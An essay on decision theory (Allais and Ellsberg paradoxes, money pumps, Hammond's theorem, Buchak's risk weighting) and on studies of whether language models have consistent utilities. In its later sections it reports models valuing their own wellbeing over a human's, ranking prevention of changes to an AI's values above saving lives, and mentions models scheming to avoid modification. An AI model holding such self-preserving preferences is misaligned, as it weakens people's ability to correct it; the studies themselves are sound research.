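Alice and Bob must also decide how to divide their two extra peppers. Their utility functions alone don't determine the split, because they provide no common scale for comparing a pepper for Alice with a pepper for Bob. Soares says they also need a shared idea of what is fair, such as giving each a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals. Rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change the division this rule gives.

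Harsanyi proved that if the members of a group agree about the probabilities, a policy that can't be improved for one member without harming another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that when the members' beliefs differ, such a policy instead gives more weight over time to those whose beliefs have predicted events better.

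*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) illustrates this with two people and a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Suppose a light is about to turn red or green. The first person is 90% sure it will be red, and the second is 90% sure it will be green. They could agree that the first gets the whole cake if the light is red and the second gets it if the light is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from splitting the cake evenly.

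No fixed weights lead to this bet. If the first person's utility has weight *r* and the second's has weight 1 − *r*, giving the first the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to the second scores 30(1 − *r*), and sharing scores 20. Whatever the colour of the light, the first person should get the whole cake only if *r* is at least 2/3, and the second only if *r* is at most 1/3. Both people prefer the bet to sharing, but if they make it, they will not act like a single agent with one fixed utility function over divisions of the cake.

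## Agents whose choices among lotteries break the independence axiom

An agent can rank every lottery without cycles and still have no utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. One example is Dana, who values a lottery at the midpoint between its average outcome and its worst outcome. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people behave rather like Dana.

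### The Allais choices

Yudkowsky adapts the example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

According to Yudkowsky, most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 45% chance of $5 million in the second. The usual explanation is that people value certainty, while the difference between a 50% and a 45% chance seems small.

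The second choice is the first with both chances halved, so independence requires the same answer to both. No utility function over money fits the common answers. If winning nothing has utility 0, they imply:

- First choice: *u*($1 million) > 0.9 × *u*($5 million).
- Second choice: 0.45 × *u*($5 million) > 0.5 × *u*($1 million), and so 0.9 × *u*($5 million) > *u*($1 million).

These contradict each other however quickly the value of extra money diminishes. Yudkowsky suggests asking whether another $4 million would improve your life at least one ninth as much as the first million. If the improvement would be exactly one ninth as large, the options are equally good in both choices. If it would be larger, the riskier option is better both times, and if smaller, the safer one is.

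Allais's own version changes the chances differently. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing that $1 million with nothing in each option produces the second choice. Someone who takes the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second therefore violates independence. Researchers call this pattern the common-consequence effect, and the pattern in Yudkowsky's version the common-ratio effect.

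### How robust the pattern is

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed data from 39 articles, covering 143 experimental designs and 14,909 observations. They found that the effect depends systematically on the design, and is more likely under conditions such as a large cut in the chances of winning in the second choice and a middle prize close to the top one. Yudkowsky's version only halves the chances, and its middle prize is a fifth of the top one, so we should not assume that most people would give the common answers to his questions.

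Some people do the opposite, taking the riskier option first and the safer one second, which violates independence just as much. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* notes that this pattern is common in some sets of problems, such as those that cut the chances by a smaller factor. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko report that Allais's original pattern also tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split the probability equally between the best and worst prizes.

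Random mistakes could produce the common-ratio effect even if nobody had these preferences. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option in both choices but makes more mistakes in the second because its options are closer in value. If 80% choose the safer option the first time and 55% the second time, and their mistakes are independent, 36% will switch from safer to riskier and only 11% from riskier to safer.

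Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this explanation in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, using new experiments and a method that assumes no particular theory of choice or of mistakes. They found a systematic preference for both patterns that noise cannot explain. So some people really do have these preferences, although how many people show them depends heavily on the question.

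### Two pennies and a switch

Yudkowsky turns the pattern into a money pump. A switch has two settings, A for the certain $1 million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at A. Someone will toss a coin. You get nothing on heads and whatever the switch is set to on tails. Before the toss, A therefore gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million. If you have the common preferences, you will pay a penny to move the switch to B before the toss, and another penny to move it back to A if the coin lands tails.

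You end up two cents poorer on tails and one cent poorer on heads than if you had left the switch alone. But you lose this money only if you don't think ahead. If you know you will move the switch back, you have no reason to spend the first penny, because it buys nothing.

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that also works on people who think ahead. Applied to the switch, it starts at setting B. If the coin lands tails, the exploiter will offer to move the switch to A for free. Before the toss, you can pay a penny to cancel that offer:

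| What you do | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay, then refuse the free move | Nothing | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Refuse to pay, then accept the free move | Nothing | $1 million |
| Pay to cancel the offer | Lose 1 cent | 90% chance of $5 million, minus 1 cent |

You know that after tails you would accept the free move, because you prefer $1 million for certain to the gamble. So if you don't pay, you have a 50% chance of $1 million, which you like less than paying a penny for a 45% chance of $5 million. You therefore pay, although refusing both offers would leave you a penny better off whether the coin landed heads or tails.

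This pump works only on people whose preference reverses. Independence also rules out preferring the certain million in the first choice and being indifferent in the second. Gustafsson deals with this case by replacing the million with a slightly smaller sum that the person still prefers to the 90% gamble. The person likes a 50% chance of this sum less than a 50% chance of the million, and so less than the 45% chance of $5 million. Their preference now reverses, so the pump works on them too.

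Thornley objects that Gustafsson's arguments assume completeness. This objection applies to the argument for the full independence axiom. The money pump against reversals doesn't need completeness, but it does assume that you judge the free move only by what can still happen after the coin lands tails.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, shows how much follows from that assumption. The theorem concerns rules that specify which options are acceptable at every point of a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events. It has two main requirements:

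- The agent follows its plans. If it could reach the same prospects by deciding before a coin toss or after it, the timing makes no difference to which ones it ends up with.
- The agent judges each choice only by what is still possible, and so chooses as it would if the earlier part of the tree had never existed.

The common Allais preferences cannot meet both requirements. With these preferences, you choose the 45% chance of $5 million if you have to decide before the toss. Deciding after the toss would make the same prospects available, so by the first requirement you should take the 90% gamble after tails. By the second requirement, you should choose after tails as if there had been no toss, which means taking the certain million. The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries mixed with the same third one, so the two requirements together imply independence.

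If the rule covers every finite decision tree, it also ranks all lotteries completely and transitively. If small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary of the premises and conclusions in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote it, and Hammond called it very good.

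Completeness follows easily from the theorem's assumption that at least one option is always acceptable under the rule. If both options in a pair are acceptable, they count as equally good. Grilo replied to a reader that an agent that couldn't compare the options and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way. That is true of a single pair, but adding a dollar to one option reveals the difference. Erin must refuse the lower salary only if she has already turned down the higher one, so she breaks the requirement to judge each choice only by what is still possible.

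### Keeping to a plan

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove that postulate from the others, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found consistent geometries without it. The essay points out that Hammond's requirements imply independence, but that an agent can keep the first requirement, give up the second and still be safe from money pumps.

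Edward McClennen developed this idea, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole decision tree and then carries it out. In Gustafsson's pump, it plans to leave the switch at B and refuse both offers. It gets the 45% chance of $5 million without paying anything, but if the coin lands tails, it must turn down a guaranteed $1 million that it would otherwise have preferred.

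The alternative is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. *On The Independence Axiom* originally described this as another way to avoid money pumps. Thornley objected in a comment that someone who pays for what they could have kept for free has been money-pumped, even if they foresaw every step. The essay now includes a correction accepting this objection. A sophisticated agent escapes Yudkowsky's pump by refusing to pay the first penny, but it pays to cancel the free move in Gustafsson's.

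Some cases make resolute choice look sensible. Suppose a parent has one car to give to one of two children, and would rather toss a coin than pick one. Independence forbids this preference if the parent is indifferent about which child gets the car. If the coin favours the daughter, a resolute parent gives her the car, but a parent who considered only what was still possible would want to toss again after every result and would never give the car away.

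In another case, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if convinced that the traveller will pay $100 in town. A sophisticated traveller who knows that they will prefer to keep the money once they are safe cannot convince the driver. This is a good reason to want to be able to keep promises, but not to violate independence, because a traveller who satisfies all four axioms can have the same problem.

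*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six ways an agent might keep to a plan and argues against each:

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its preferences. | This is irrational if its preferences already reflect everything it cares about. |
| It changes its preferences. | This does not defend the preferences it had before. |
| It becomes unable to deviate. | People who have made plans can still break them. If the agent could bind itself, that would be an extra option, and the exploiter's problem did not include it. |
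| It has a second-order preference for keeping to plans. | Its overall preferences should already include this one. |
| It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it once the original reasons have gone. |
| It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate. | This does not help an agent that does prefer to deviate. |

The last approach resembles Thornley's policy for agents with gaps, but gaps are easier to defend than the Allais preferences because Erin can refuse the lower salary without acting against any of her preferences. Someone who leaves the switch at B after the coin lands tails is turning down a million dollars, which they would strictly prefer if they faced the same choice without the coin toss.

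Thornley raised Gustafsson's objections with the essay's author, who replied that a resolute agent's preference is for the plan as a whole, so the agent neither acts against its preference nor revises it. This is consistent, but after the coin lands tails, the agent must still care about what would have happened on heads. It turns down the certain million only because heads would have left it with nothing.

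Gustafsson considers this as unreasonable as caring about a sunk cost. That is a serious objection to calling the preferences rational, but it gives less reason to expect competition to eliminate such agents, because a resolute agent does not lose the penny.

### Disappointment

The parent can also avoid the problem by treating "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the car because I picked her" as different outcomes. Caring about the difference is reasonable, and a utility function over these more detailed outcomes fits the parent's choices.

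Thornley makes a similar suggestion about the Allais choices. Winning nothing may be worse when you had only a 1% chance of doing so, as in Allais's own version, than when you never expected much. The same idea can explain the common answers in Yudkowsky's version. Suppose $5 million has utility 1, $1 million has utility 0.85 and winning nothing ordinarily has utility 0. The 90% gamble then has an expected utility of 0.9, which is higher than the certain million's 0.85. But if disappointment lowers the utility of losing that gamble to −0.6, its expected utility falls to 0.84, and the certain million is better. In the second choice, where losing is no great surprise, the 45% chance of $5 million still has a higher expected utility (0.45) than the 50% chance of $1 million (0.425).

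The disappointment in this example is large, more than half the difference between winning nothing and winning $5 million. It could be much smaller for someone who was nearly indifferent in the first choice. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings matter, but doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. Another defence of certainty is that it helps people plan. Yudkowsky replies that it can't help much here, since you have only a minute before the gamble.

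*On The Independence Axiom* objects that if we can always count feelings as part of the outcomes, no choices could ever violate independence. As with the utility functions over whole histories, the answer is to limit what counts as a different outcome. Gustafsson distinguishes two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. Some choices can then violate the axiom, but we can't apply it without first judging which differences it is rational to care about.

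We can also test whether disappointment explains the common Allais choices. One reader of the essay suggested giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser how much it received. Another said they would still make the common choices if the sums were large. The readers worried that the answers might depend on how much use the charity had for extra money. But no rate of diminishing returns can explain the common pattern, so that pattern would still be evidence against expected utility. Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment like this.

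### Risk-weighted expected utility

We can also leave the outcomes as they are and change how the agent combines them. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish between two reasons for avoiding risk. One person may prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 because they need $50 for a bus ticket and have little use for more. Another may value the second $50 as much as the first but still want to be sure of getting something. In expected utility theory, the only explanation for either preference is that the second $50 is worth less to the person than the first.

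Explaining risk aversion by the diminishing value of money has implausible consequences for larger bets. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they are. If this is because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, the value of a dollar must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every $210 of extra wealth. The utility they could gain from extra money, however much they received, would then be limited. Buchak cites Matthew Rabin's proof that this person must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining *any* amount. Hardly anyone would do that, though many people would turn down the small bet.

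Buchak's theory adds a risk function *r*, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight between 0 and 1. It never decreases as the probability rises, and *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If a lottery's outcomes, from worst to best, are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. The agent starts with the worst outcome, which it is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by its weight. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

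For example, suppose that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and each dollar adds 1 to utility. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth 0 + (½)² × 100, or $25. A lottery with a 50% chance of $1, a 25% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $4 is worth

1 + (½)² × 1 + (¼)² × 2 = 1.375,

although its average prize is $2.

This risk function can explain Allais's own version of the choices. Suppose nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1, and $5 million has utility 2. The certain million is worth 1, more than the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing, which is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.11² = 0.0121.

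Squaring can't explain Yudkowsky's version, though, because halving both probabilities then divides both values by four. Dana's rule does better. It is also a case of Buchak's theory, with *r*(*p*) = *p*/2 for any probability below 1. If the utilities of $1 million and $5 million are 0.8 and 1, Dana makes both of the common choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.8 | 0.45 |
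| Second choice | 0.2 | 0.225 |

Buchak treats the risk function as separate from an agent's beliefs and desires. Two people can agree on the probabilities and on how much each prize is worth, yet one gives priority to a good worst case and the other to a chance of something excellent. Buchak thinks rational people can strike this balance differently, just as they can want different things.

Whether such an agent has a utility function depends on what we mean by the term. Its choices do not maximize the expected value of any utility function. But Buchak proves that if its preferences satisfy a weaker set of axioms, they determine its utilities (up to the choice of zero and unit), its probabilities and its risk function. The weaker axioms do not remove the problem of the switch, however. After tails, Dana still prefers the certain million she had planned to turn down, so she too must be resolute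 or risk paying the penny.

### Does maximising growth break the axiom?

*On The Independence Axiom* gives an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth as an example of rational resolute choice. The idea comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a fair coin increases whatever you bet by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. On average, each toss adds 5% to your bet. But if you bet everything each time, a head and a tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. If you bet a quarter of your wealth each time, a head and a tail multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows.

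Betting a quarter of your wealth on each toss maximises its long-run growth rate. As one critic of the essay points out, it also maximises the expected logarithm of your wealth. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth therefore places the same bets, and it satisfies independence. It doesn't need to be resolute to keep to this plan, because betting a quarter of its current wealth is still best whatever happened on earlier tosses.

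The author replies that the two agents differ when gains and losses are fixed amounts instead of percentages. The growth maximiser then values wealth in proportion to its size, while the other agent still values it by its logarithm. Changing what two gambles are mixed with can therefore change which one the growth maximiser prefers. The critic answers that, for small bets, the change in the logarithm of wealth is almost proportional to the money won or lost, and that ignoring risk in large bets could ruin an agent that wants to grow.

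A single coin toss shows the problem with the author's reply. Suppose you have $100 and a bet on the toss would leave you with either $60 or $150. The growth maximiser refuses the bet if we describe it as losing 40% or gaining 50%, but accepts it if we describe it as losing $40 or gaining $50. Both descriptions give the same lottery over final wealth, so an agent that treats them differently has no single ranking of such lotteries to which we could apply independence. If the description matters because it determines how later bets would work, those later bets should be included in the lottery.

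An agent may also have goals other than growing its wealth. Another reader imagined having $1 and wanting something that costs $2. If the coin toss is the only way to get the other dollar, repeatedly betting everything may be sensible even though it shrinks wealth in the long run.

The essay's direct defence of the Allais preferences is even weaker. It argues that people with a large safety net can safely take more risks. As a reader noticed, this predicts the opposite of what people do. In Allais's version, the shared 89% chance pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, but people take the safer option in the first.

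### Betting on an urn

In Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, people break the same axiom when they bet on unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black, and adding yellow raises the chance of winning each bet by the same amount.

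The essay defends these preferences by arguing that wealth grows more slowly, on average, when the probability of winning is unknown, but its formula for the growth rate doesn't support this. If you bet a fraction *f* of your wealth at even odds and win with probability *p*, the formula gives a growth rate of *p* × log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*). This is linear in *p*, so the expected growth rate depends only on the average value of *p*. For example, if you bet 20% of your wealth and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, your expected growth rate is the same as with a known 50% chance.

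Gustafsson has a money pump for Ellsberg's preferences too. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet you hold. On heads you hold red or yellow, and the exploiter offers to swap it for black or yellow for two cents. On tails you hold black, and the exploiter offers to swap it for red for two cents. You prefer the new bet either way, so you would pay:

| | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
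| Without swapping, you win if the coin lands | Heads | Tails | Heads |
| After swapping, you win if the coin lands | Tails | Heads | Heads |

Whatever the colour of the ball, you have a 50% chance of winning with or without the swaps, so the swaps only cost you two cents. If you foresee this, you will pay the exploiter one cent before the toss to go away, though you could have refused every offer for free.

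*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) gives a simpler argument that also covers people who prefer unknown probabilities. The argument does not assume that rational agents expect to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, an assumption that critics of such arguments often reject.

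## Whether AI systems come to have a consistent valuation

An AI system might end up behaving as if it had a utility function even if nobody gave it one. Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system able to improve itself would notice that it was wasting resources and correct this. Yudkowsky adds that if we can see that a system has paid a penny to get back the slice it started with, a more capable system should be able to see it too, so we won't be able to recognise any waste that remains. Both conclude that capable systems will look like utility maximisers.

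This doesn't quite follow, because Erin can avoid every loss without settling how much a day off is worth. The conclusion could still be roughly right if training and competition push AI systems towards consistent preferences. How strongly they do so is partly an empirical question, and researchers have started to measure the consistency of language models.

### Incentives without guarantees

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes three ways the disadvantages of inconsistency could change AI systems. A system may revise its own preferences, its makers may correct it or select a better one, or more consistent competitors may displace it.

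In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more to add morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to make its choices more consistent.

What a system wants can affect how it will change, even when its present behaviour fits some utility function. Grace illustrates this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars stand still, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple resolve their conflict.

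Suppose an agent is willing either to buy or not to buy a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Grace also guesses that, if such an agent changes, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so be better at getting what it wants. This is plausible, although the agent could also avoid losses as Erin does.

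An inconsistent agent may have an incentive to become consistent and still not do so. AI Impacts lists four conditions that such an agent must roughly meet to reform itself without outside help. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, respond to that loss by becoming more consistent, and be able to alter its preferences. An agent that loses money through a circle of trades might fail the third condition by concluding that losing money is good, since it liked every trade.

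The philosopher Adam Bales argues that removing inconsistencies can cost more than it saves. Suppose a shopping assistant loses $5 a year through circular trades among 1,000 products. Comparing all 499,500 pairs of products at a tenth of a cent each would cost about $500, which would take a century to recover. We should therefore expect the most pressure to become consistent on preferences that often guide expensive trades, and little on preferences about choices that a system never faces.

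Grace points out that people still make the common Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. This shows that the pressure on people to choose consistently has been weak, but developers can change an AI system much faster than evolution changes a species.

Developers may also want something other than consistency. In another of Grace's examples, a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but the user's assistant buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant's preferences are consistent, yet the user has a reason to change them. Users and makers push a system towards their own valuations, which may not be consistent.

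### Other ways to be stable

Anna Salamon asks, in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, whether expected utility maximisers are only one of several kinds of mind that could last. People who try to calculate expected utilities may get better at it, but people who follow some other pattern may get better at that too. Language models are ambiguous evidence because they learn from human writing, which includes predictions that AI systems will behave like maximisers. A model that schemes to protect itself from changes could be doing what any capable mind would do, or imitating those predictions.

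Salamon's tentative example of another stable pattern is an economy. It has no fixed utility function, because its members gain and lose wealth, and it can violate independence. Suppose the highest bidder decides whether a town square gets a playground or a stage. A family by the river has $60 and wants the playground, and an actor has $40 and wants the stage, so the town gets a playground. Now suppose a flood might destroy the square. The family spends $30 on insurance, so the actor outbids them if there is no flood. Adding the same chance of a flood to both options has changed which one the town chooses if no flood comes.

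Economies nevertheless become more powerful over time. Salamon admits not knowing how an economy would protect itself from thieves and invaders, but also doesn't know how a utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

One reader replied that agents that care only about the distant future will, other things equal, affect it the most. The reader also thought that other desires could be stable, since an agent that wants to be helpful is unlikely to plan to stop wanting that. Salamon answered that even an agent with a single goal might create agents with different goals. For example, an agent that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who enjoy all of mathematics and need little supervision. Competition therefore need not fill the world with single-minded maximisers, though nobody has shown which other designs would last.

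### Fitting utilities to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

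They then fitted a utility function with random noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. For example, if the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are ½, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

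This is primarily a test of whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking. The fitted utilities predicted the answers better for more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

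The distance between two outcomes here depends on how reliably the model gives the same answer, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction it depends on which gambles the agent would accept. The two distances need not agree, so Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries separately.

Researchers treated a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, as one more outcome, fitted a utility to it, and compared that utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller for more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when an outcome was a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. In those cases, the correlation between the error and the MMLU score was about −0.68. These results suggest that models come closer to the expected-utility property as they become more capable,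 but an average error does not show which axioms a model satisfies.

The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *b* depend on the country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

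These rates come from GPT-4o's ranking of descriptions. GPT-4o did not spend a budget or give up anything it had, so the rates test resource trade-offs only indirectly. The curve also has strange implications for lotteries. If *a* is positive and a model ranks gambles by the average of *U*, it would rather save ten people for certain than toss a coin between saving one and saving ninety, because ln 10 is about 2.30 and the average of ln 1 and ln 90 is about 2.25. Robert, who counts every life equally, would take the coin toss.

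The models probably did not become consistent to avoid exploitation, since they had no history of losing lives in bad trades. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also had more similar utilities, and suggest that the models learned these utilities from overlapping text.

### What a choice between A and B hides

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Suppose it has a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and the gap remains when we add a dollar to the egg. What we observe depends on how it picks an answer:

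- If it always picks the first option, swapping the order makes the egg and the album look equally good.
- If it picks whichever comes first in the alphabet, it seems to prefer the album to the egg.
- If it tosses a coin each time, there is a one-in-four chance that it picks the egg over the album and the album over the egg with a dollar. Since it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, its choices then form a circle.

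In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, and so appear irrational to a machine that learns from those choices. Developers often train language models on such choices, by asking people which of two answers is better.

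Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, and they found that more capable models were more decisive. But a model may answer decisively because it has a fixed habit for choosing between options it can't rank. A better test would let the model decline to choose, and then check whether slightly improving one option leads the model to choose it.

### One ranking or several

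When a model's answers form circles, the cause might be random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), using seven models with public weights. The models compared 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill.

If a model has one ranking and the noise has the same distribution for every item, its choice probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if it usually picks X over Y and Y over Z, it must pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all the tests, the models violated this condition by more than such noise could explain.

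This does not by itself refute the method in *Utility Engineering*, which allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 9, ½ and ½. The formula then gives an 84% chance of picking Y over Z but only a 74% chance of picking X over Z, even though X ranks above Y. A cycle of majority choices is stronger evidence against a single ranking. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking can produce this pattern under the formula, whatever the variances.

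A mixture of rankings can produce it. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

It will pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains for half-lives and the runaway car. They compare the model to a parliament in which one member, chosen at random, decides each question, so it does not need unanimity as the pizza committee does.

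For the runaway car, one ranking was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 4 31B, which protected children and pregnant women, while describing those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took nearly five. But several rankings need not mean several sets of values. Describing DeepSeek-R1's answers about city populations also took about three rankings, with Denver third in two of them and 41st in the most common one. The model was confused about a fact there, and its moral answers could be partly confused too.

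### The same question in another setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the *Utility Engineering* method while giving the models different tasks. Five models compared every pair from a set of 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two settings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI system's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. This was true for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

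To compare trade-offs, the researchers gave "no change" a utility of 0 and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The researchers call these ratios exchange rates, which is accurate only if utility grows in proportion to quantity. For example, if saving a life has twice the utility of gaining $1 million, the life is worth $2 million only if the second million adds as much utility as the first. Even without that assumption, the ratios show that the models did not have one cardinal utility function for all five settings.

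Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. Greater capability may make a model more consistent within one setting and also make it adapt more between settings, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects such a post to favour, and Trhlik and colleagues do not distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. In either case, someone who uses the model to make decisions can waste money if it trades resources at different rates in different tasks.

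Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested resource trade-offs more directly in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, but the preferences belong to an imaginary customer described in the prompt. They asked six models how much the customer would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another.

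Suppose a model answers that a customer would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and the rooms cost $200 and $180. The first room is worth $100 more than its price and the second $70 more, so the customer should be indifferent between them if the second becomes $30 cheaper. If the model instead answers that the customer would be indifferent if the second room cost $10 more, no dollar values for the rooms fit all its answers.

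Five of the six models failed this test in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four. The best-fitting dollar values still left a typical error of 2–6% of the price for flights and flats and 19–45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2–13% of the direct comparisons, depending on the model.

The test assumes that every dollar matters equally to the customer. This could be wrong for someone on a tight budget, so some of the failures might be compatible with a more complicated utility function. Ford and colleagues also point out that people give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study did not test any people for comparison.

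### Lotteries, portfolios and budgets

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models comply with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models complied more often when they generated reasoning before answering. This is the most direct of these tests of the first condition, but it doesn't establish why the models complied.

When the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it switched from a certain sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average winnings exceeded that sum. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. An agent that always chooses the option with the higher average payout satisfies all four axioms, and its utility is the amount of money. The model may be consistent because it is applying a formula from its training, as a student would in an exam.

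The rule was also easy to disturb. When the prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the odds were very good. Without that prompt, it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. That preference alone is compatible with expected utility, because the model might think the unknown chance is below 50%. To reproduce Ellsberg's paradox, it would also have to avoid the unknown chance when betting on the opposite result.

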